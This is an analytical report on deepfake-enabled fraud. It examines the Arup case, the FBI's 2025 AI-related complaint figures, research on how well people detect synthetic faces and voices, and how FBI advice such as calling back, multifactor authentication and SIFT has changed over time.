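Arup's experience was also far from typical. The legislator had asked the Hong Kong government about a study that found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in the city in early 2024. Police had counted deepfake frauds separately since 2023 and had recorded three by the end of May 2024: the loan syndicate, Arup, and a trading company that lost nearly HK$4 million to another fake finance chief. Arup accounted for 98% of the money lost. Greig believes that such frauds happen more often than people realize, and he may well be right, since companies rarely want to publicize them. But the known cases suggest that these frauds were still rare, though the losses were occasionally enormous.

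### What the FBI's 2025 figures measure

For 2025, IC3 published its first count of complaints that mention AI. Dividing the AI-related figures by the totals gives these shares:

| | AI-related | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints, all crimes | 22,364 | 1,008,597 | 2.2% |
| Losses, all crimes | $893 million | $20.877 billion | 4.3% |
| Complaints, BEC | 135 | 24,768 | 0.5% |
| Losses, BEC | $30 million | $3.047 billion | 1.0% |
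| Losses, investment fraud | $632 million | $8.649 billion | 7.3% |

The BEC figures, which matter most for (d), are small, but the average AI-related BEC complaint involved a loss of about $224,000, compared with $123,000 for BEC as a whole. AI may make the fraud more profitable, or companies may investigate large losses more thoroughly and so find the AI. With only 135 complaints, a few big cases could also explain the difference, since one fraud the size of Arup's would make up about 85% of the $30 million in losses.

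In the FBI's tables, the AI-related figures for individual crime types add up to 13,496 complaints and $799 million, leaving almost 8,900 AI-related complaints and $95 million in losses not assigned to any type. Even if all $95 million came from BEC, the AI-related share of BEC losses would be only about 4%.

These shares could be too low because many victims don't notice the AI. An employee who pays after reading a well-written email has no reason to suspect that a chatbot wrote it, and someone who believes a cloned voice may never learn it was fake. The FBI makes the same point about investment fraud. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) therefore treats the $893 million as a minimum.

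But the FBI applies the AI label to any complaint that "contains a reference" to AI. This includes complaints about romance scammers who use a chatbot to write their messages but don't fake a face or voice. Generated text counts as synthetic content under the notice's definition, but it isn't the kind of impersonation the FBI meant by BIC. Read literally, the label would even cover a bogus investment in an AI company, whether or not the scammer used AI. The $893 million is therefore a floor for losses to AI-assisted crime only if such cases are few, and it is a poor measure of how much money criminals took with deepfakes.

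Many victims also never file a complaint. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. The surveys behind that number date from 2005 to 2017. If the rate still holds, there are about 20 times as many victims as complaints. Including the missing victims would raise the dollar amounts, but the shares in the table would change only if victims of AI-related fraud were more or less likely to complain than other victims.

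Some published estimates are much higher than the FBI's. Raza writes that the bureau has documented synthetic-media fraud with losses "in the billions", more than the AI-related total for 2025. Most likely, the larger figure includes whole categories such as BEC, most of which has no known connection to AI. Raza seems aware of the problem, since the paper compares harms by complaint counts to avoid the ambiguity of BEC losses. Fortune's *Boards aren't ready for the AI age* (2026) puts deepfake fraud against American companies at $1.1 billion in 2025, up from $360 million a year earlier. That is about 36 times the FBI's figure for AI-related BEC. Companies may leave a great deal of fraud unreported to the FBI, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

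This evidence does not show whether criminals "increasingly" use synthetic content, because IC3 did not use the AI label in 2023 or 2024. Mengesha and colleagues tried to use other sources to work out the trend in deepfake investment scams. Investment fraud complaints of all kinds rose by half from 2024 to 2025, and the researchers thought AI use had probably risen too. They could not tell whether the scams were becoming more effective or just more numerous, because nobody counts failed attempts.

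The overall BEC figures offer some evidence about (d). Reported BEC losses grew from $2.4 billion in 2021 to just over $3 billion in 2025, while losses from all the crimes IC3 tracks tripled, from $6.9 billion to $20.9 billion, so BEC's share of the total fell from about 35% to 15%. If imitated executives had transformed business fraud, that share would probably have risen. Better defences against email fraud could be hiding some growth in impersonation, but only modest growth.

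### Businesses and the public

Large companies take the threat seriously. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, quotes the investment firm Blackstone warning that criminals could use AI to impersonate the firm or its employees. Another company mentions phishing and fake voices or images that could defeat its security software. These statements describe what might happen, and companies have legal reasons to disclose any plausible risk, so the statements are better evidence of concern than of losses.

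Fake job applicants remain a danger mainly to businesses. In 2025 the FBI issued two public warnings, one about data extortion and one about threats to American businesses, by North Korean IT workers who take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. These workers resemble the applicants of June 2022, but a case supports the FBI's forecast only if the worker used a synthetic face or voice, not just stolen papers.

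The impersonation of government officials threatens both individuals and companies. The FBI warned in May 2025, and again in December, that criminals were posing as senior American officials in messages. According to Fortune, executives now also face AI-generated voices of officials, board members and business partners. Still, only 260 of the 32,424 complaints about government impersonation in 2025 mentioned AI. They accounted for $7 million of the $798 million lost.

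The public bears most of the recorded losses. Investment fraud made up about 71% of all AI-related losses in 2025, while BEC made up about 3%. Some criminals promote fake investment clubs with AI-generated videos of celebrities and chief executives. Others clone a relative's voice to ask for emergency money, a scam that cost victims more than $5 million in 2025. In December 2025 the FBI also warned about criminals who demand ransom for kidnappings that never happened and send families altered media as proof of life.

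## The notice's advice on spotting and resisting fakes

In the notice, the FBI explained how to look for flaws in a picture or video and how to check a source or request by other means. The advice about flaws has aged badly because it depended on the weaknesses of 2021's generators. Checking by other means can work however good the fake is, although it also has gaps.

### The flaws of 2021

According to WilmerHale, the FBI told people to check profile photos for distortions around the pupils and earlobes, blurry backgrounds and other visual errors. For video, The Debrief quoted a warning about glitches in head and torso movements and lips out of sync with the sound. The least obvious sign was eye position, which CyberScoop explained can be the same across many generated profile pictures.

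That sign most likely comes from the training photos. StyleGAN2, the leading face generator of the time, learned from 70,000 portraits from the photo site Flickr. Software had aligned and cropped each one so that the face filled most of the frame. Aligning the faces puts the eyes in nearly the same spot in every photo, and a GAN trained on those photos will tend to put them there too.

An investigator with fifty suspicious accounts can overlay their photos and see that the eyes line up, but an employee looking at a single LinkedIn profile has nothing to compare it with. An operator can also defeat the test by tilting or cropping the picture. Real photos often show the other signs too, such as a blurry background.

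### Whether people can use the signs

Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg (2022) tested this sort of advice on StyleGAN2 faces in *Testing Human Ability To Detect "Deepfake" Images of Human Faces*. They randomly assigned 280 people to four groups. One group looked at 20 labelled fakes beforehand. Another read a list of ten telltale features, including mismatched earrings, strange clothing and backgrounds that bleed into the person. A third read the same list and also had reminders under every picture. The control group ranked greeting messages. Everyone then judged whether each of 20 faces, drawn from a pool of 50 real and 50 fake ones, was real or fake.

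The control group got 60% right and the group with reminders got 64%, where guessing would give 50%. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Bray and colleagues had planned a sample large enough to detect a moderate effect, so a four-point gain could be real, but it would still be small. Participants were confident in their answers whether or not those answers were right.

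The advice mostly made people more suspicious. People given reminders caught 69% of the fakes, compared with 52% in the control group, but they recognized only 60% of the real photos, compared with 68% in the control group.

This matters a lot outside the laboratory, where fakes are much rarer. The highest estimate from the random sample of Twitter users was that about 4 in 10,000 had a GAN face. If people checked 10,000 accounts and performed as they did in the experiment, those with reminders would catch about three of the four fakes and wrongly accuse about 3,950 real users. Those without any advice would catch about two and wrongly accuse about 3,160. Accusations would be more likely to be right if people examined only accounts that already looked suspicious, but mostly because those accounts are more likely to be fake to begin with.

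Training with practice may help more than a list. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested people on faces made with the newer StyleGAN3. Without training, ordinary participants recognized only about 30% of the fakes, which is worse than chance. Others first spent about five minutes looking at examples of flaws, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth, and judging practice faces with feedback after each one. They did significantly better than the untrained group. "Super-recognizers", people with an exceptional ability to recognize faces, started out better and improved by about as much, which brought them above chance.

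Gray and colleagues recruited new people for the training instead of assigning participants at random, so differences between the groups could explain part of the gain. Bray and colleagues had made the same criticism of an earlier experiment by Nightingale and Farid, in which accuracy was 48% without training and 59% with a tutorial and feedback. Still, feedback seems to be what a printed list lacks, and press and legal accounts describe the advice in the FBI's notice as a list. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, similarly conclude from the research that lists of cues may offer little benefit, while practice with feedback sometimes helps.

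### What diffusion models changed

*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that diffusion models don't reproduce many of the errors that GANs made. This weakens the eye test most, because an operator can ask a diffusion model for a woman in profile at a market stall, and the position of her eyes will fit the scene. Someone who has learned the signs of 2021 may even trust a newer fake more because it passes those checks.

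People can still often tell fake portraits from real photos, though. Kim and Kim tested 1,664 people on real photos and on portraits that ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 had made in July 2025. The average score was 85%, well above the about 67% a person could expect from answering "AI" every time, since two-thirds of the pictures in the pool were fake. Participants who relied on skin and surface texture, or on a painting-like look, did somewhat better. Neither cue appears in accounts of the notice.

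Other recent results are much worse. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), people judging portraits scored just above chance and improved little over repeated sessions, even though the sample probably leaned towards people familiar with AI. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* reports that people could not reliably tell ChatGPT pictures of celebrities from real photographs, even when they knew the faces. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 Microsoft study in which people identified AI images correctly 62% of the time, the same accuracy Bray and colleagues had measured with GAN faces.

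The choice of pictures probably explains much of this disagreement. Kim and Kim found ChatGPT's portraits harder to judge than Imagen's, and Bray and colleagues found that accuracy on individual images ranged from 30% to 85%. A criminal can generate a hundred faces and use the most convincing one, so average accuracy may overstate how well people detect fakes in practice. Averages also hide differences between people. Among phone users in Kim and Kim's experiment, accuracy fell by about 0.6 percentage points per year of age, a gap of roughly 24 points between a 20-year-old and a 60-year-old.

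The evidence on voices is thinner and more discouraging. Kim and Kim cite Frank and colleagues (2024), who found that people in several countries could often barely tell generated images, audio and text from human-made ones. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of synthetic legal evidence, describes a large cross-country study of the same three media, probably Frank and colleagues' study, in which people often did no better than chance. Zhang and colleagues add that software can clone a voice from three seconds of speech.

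In the best video experiment that Bray and colleagues reviewed, from around the time of the notice, participants were right about whether a clip was real 58% of the time. They called 67% of the clips authentic, although the researchers had told them that any clip was as likely to be fake as real. Neither a bonus payment nor a text about the dangers of deepfakes improved their accuracy. Lip-sync faults alerted some interviewers in 2022, but criminals who prepare a video in advance, as in the Arup case, have time to correct them.

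### Checking the source

The FBI also recommended SIFT, a four-step routine for judging information online: stop, investigate the source, find trusted coverage, and trace the original. A viewer who paused before sharing the fake surrender video of March 2022 could have asked who had posted it, looked for reports from established news outlets, and found Zelensky's own reply within hours. The viewer could have done all this without judging whether the face in the video looked real.

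Tracing the original works best on a genuine picture with a false caption, because an earlier copy with the correct caption usually exists. According to the FBI, this kind of deception was still more common than synthetic media in March 2021. Tracing can't expose a generated portrait, and finding no earlier copy proves little, since most people's private photos don't turn up in a search either.

Trusted outlets can also mislead readers, so looking for a reputable source is not always enough. The Debrief reports that the FBI described a 2017 incident in which The Independent, a British newspaper, published an article by a journalist who did not exist.

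SIFT helps least with business fraud, because there is no news coverage of a private call to the accounts department to check. For such fraud, the notice has a plainer and more useful warning, quoted by CyberScoop, not to assume that people are genuine because their profiles have photos, video or audio. That advice could have helped the well-informed people who accepted "Katie Jones" on LinkedIn, and it will still apply when fake pictures improve.

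Companies also needed a plan for communicating if someone took over their social media accounts, the FBI advised, and they needed to practise it.

### What a second login step protects

Multifactor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code from a phone, so a criminal who has stolen the finance director's password still can't open the mailbox. This makes it a good defence against the older kind of business email compromise.

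A second login step does nothing when the criminal doesn't need to log in. The Arup employee, for example, made the transfers himself. Criminals can also persuade people to hand over their codes. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) describes criminals who used text messages and AI-generated voices to pose as senior officials. Some asked for an authentication code that let them link their own device to the victim's contact list, where they could find more people to deceive. The FBI therefore tells people to turn on the second step and never to give anyone the code.

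A voice is a poor choice for the second proof of identity. Zhang and colleagues report that voice verification systems have error rates of up to 23% against high-quality synthetic speech, and the FBI has warned that criminals use cloned voices to get into bank accounts.

### Calling back

Suppose an accounts clerk takes a call from someone who sounds exactly like the finance director. The caller asks her to send $80,000 to a new supplier before the bank closes and to keep the deal quiet. The clerk says she will ring back, hangs up, and dials the director's number from the company directory.

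When the clerk calls, the director can confirm a genuine request, and the check takes two minutes. If a criminal cloned the director's voice, the real director will know nothing about the supplier. The check works however good the clone is, because the criminal doesn't control the line the clerk dialled.

An incoming call that sounds right offers no such protection, even when the screen shows the right name, because criminals can fake the caller's number. A number given by the caller or in a follow-up email may also connect to the criminal. In the 2019 fraud against the British energy company, the chief executive judged a voice on calls the criminals had placed, and the criminals in the Arup case had arranged the video call. Huffman (2026), in *AI is making financial scams harder to spot*, recommends "a call you place yourself".

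Using a phone number already on file is safer than searching for one. In July 2026 the FBI warned that sponsored search results for its own complaint site usually come from imitators, and a search for a bank's number could turn up imitators too.

Calling back still fails if a criminal has taken over the director's phone, or if the clerk sends the money anyway when nobody answers. A company can reduce the second risk with a rule that no money goes to a new account without a completed call, so the clerk doesn't have to decide under pressure whether to defy someone who sounds like her boss.

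### How the FBI's advice changed

The FBI's announcement of 3 December 2024, *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud*, included calling back among its main tips. The table compares it with the notice and with two later announcements. For March 2021, "no" means only that press and legal accounts of the notice don't mention the advice.

| Advice | March 2021 | December 2024 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
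|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look for visual flaws | Pupils, earlobes, eye position, backgrounds, lip sync | Hands, feet, teeth, eyes, jewelry, shadows, time lag | Hands, feet, facial features, jewelry, shadows, time lag | Same as December 2025 |
| Listen to tone and word choice | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Look for trusted coverage | Yes, in SIFT | No | No | Yes |
| Use multifactor authentication | Yes | No | Yes | No |
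| Call back on an independent number | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agree on a secret word | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Some of these gaps reflect the subject of each announcement. The FBI wrote the notice for companies facing propaganda as well as fraud, and the 2024 announcement for people who might lose money. SIFT is less useful to someone on the phone with a supposed grandson who is asking for bail. A secret word works well there, because a criminal can't copy it from recordings of the real grandson's voice. The July 2026 announcement was about people impersonating the FBI's complaint center, which never contacts anyone by phone.

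The FBI later replaced most of the visual signs but still advised people to look for visible flaws. Distorted hands and feet were useful signs of images from early diffusion models, as earlobes had been for GANs, and they will presumably become outdated too. In 2024 the FBI also told people to listen closely to tone and word choice to distinguish a relative's voice from a clone. In May 2025 it repeated the tip and added that the two "can sound nearly identical", which is a good reason not to rely on it. In the same announcement, the FBI acknowledged that AI-generated content is often difficult to identify.

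Another new tip in 2024 was to limit the photos and recordings of oneself online. This is possible to some extent for a private person but not for a chief executive who gives interviews, and a few seconds of speech are enough to clone a voice.

ABA Foundation's *Deepfake Media Scams* (2025), an infographic that the American bankers' charity produced with the FBI, still lists excessive blinking and odd teeth as signs of a fake. But it adds warning signs in the request itself, which are fear, urgency, secrecy and unexpected requests for money. Better software won't remove these, because a criminal usually needs the victim to pay before checking.

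On 15 October 2026, before the midterm elections, the FBI published two announcements whose tips included no visual signs of fakes. The FBI's *Scammers Exploit 2026 U.S. Midterm Election to Perpetrate Multiple Fraud Schemes* (2026) states that realistic AI voices and images make these frauds harder to detect, and tells people to confirm that contact details belong to the organization. The other announcement (FBI, 2026) advises voters to verify who produced a piece of content and consider their intent, which is close to the second step of SIFT.
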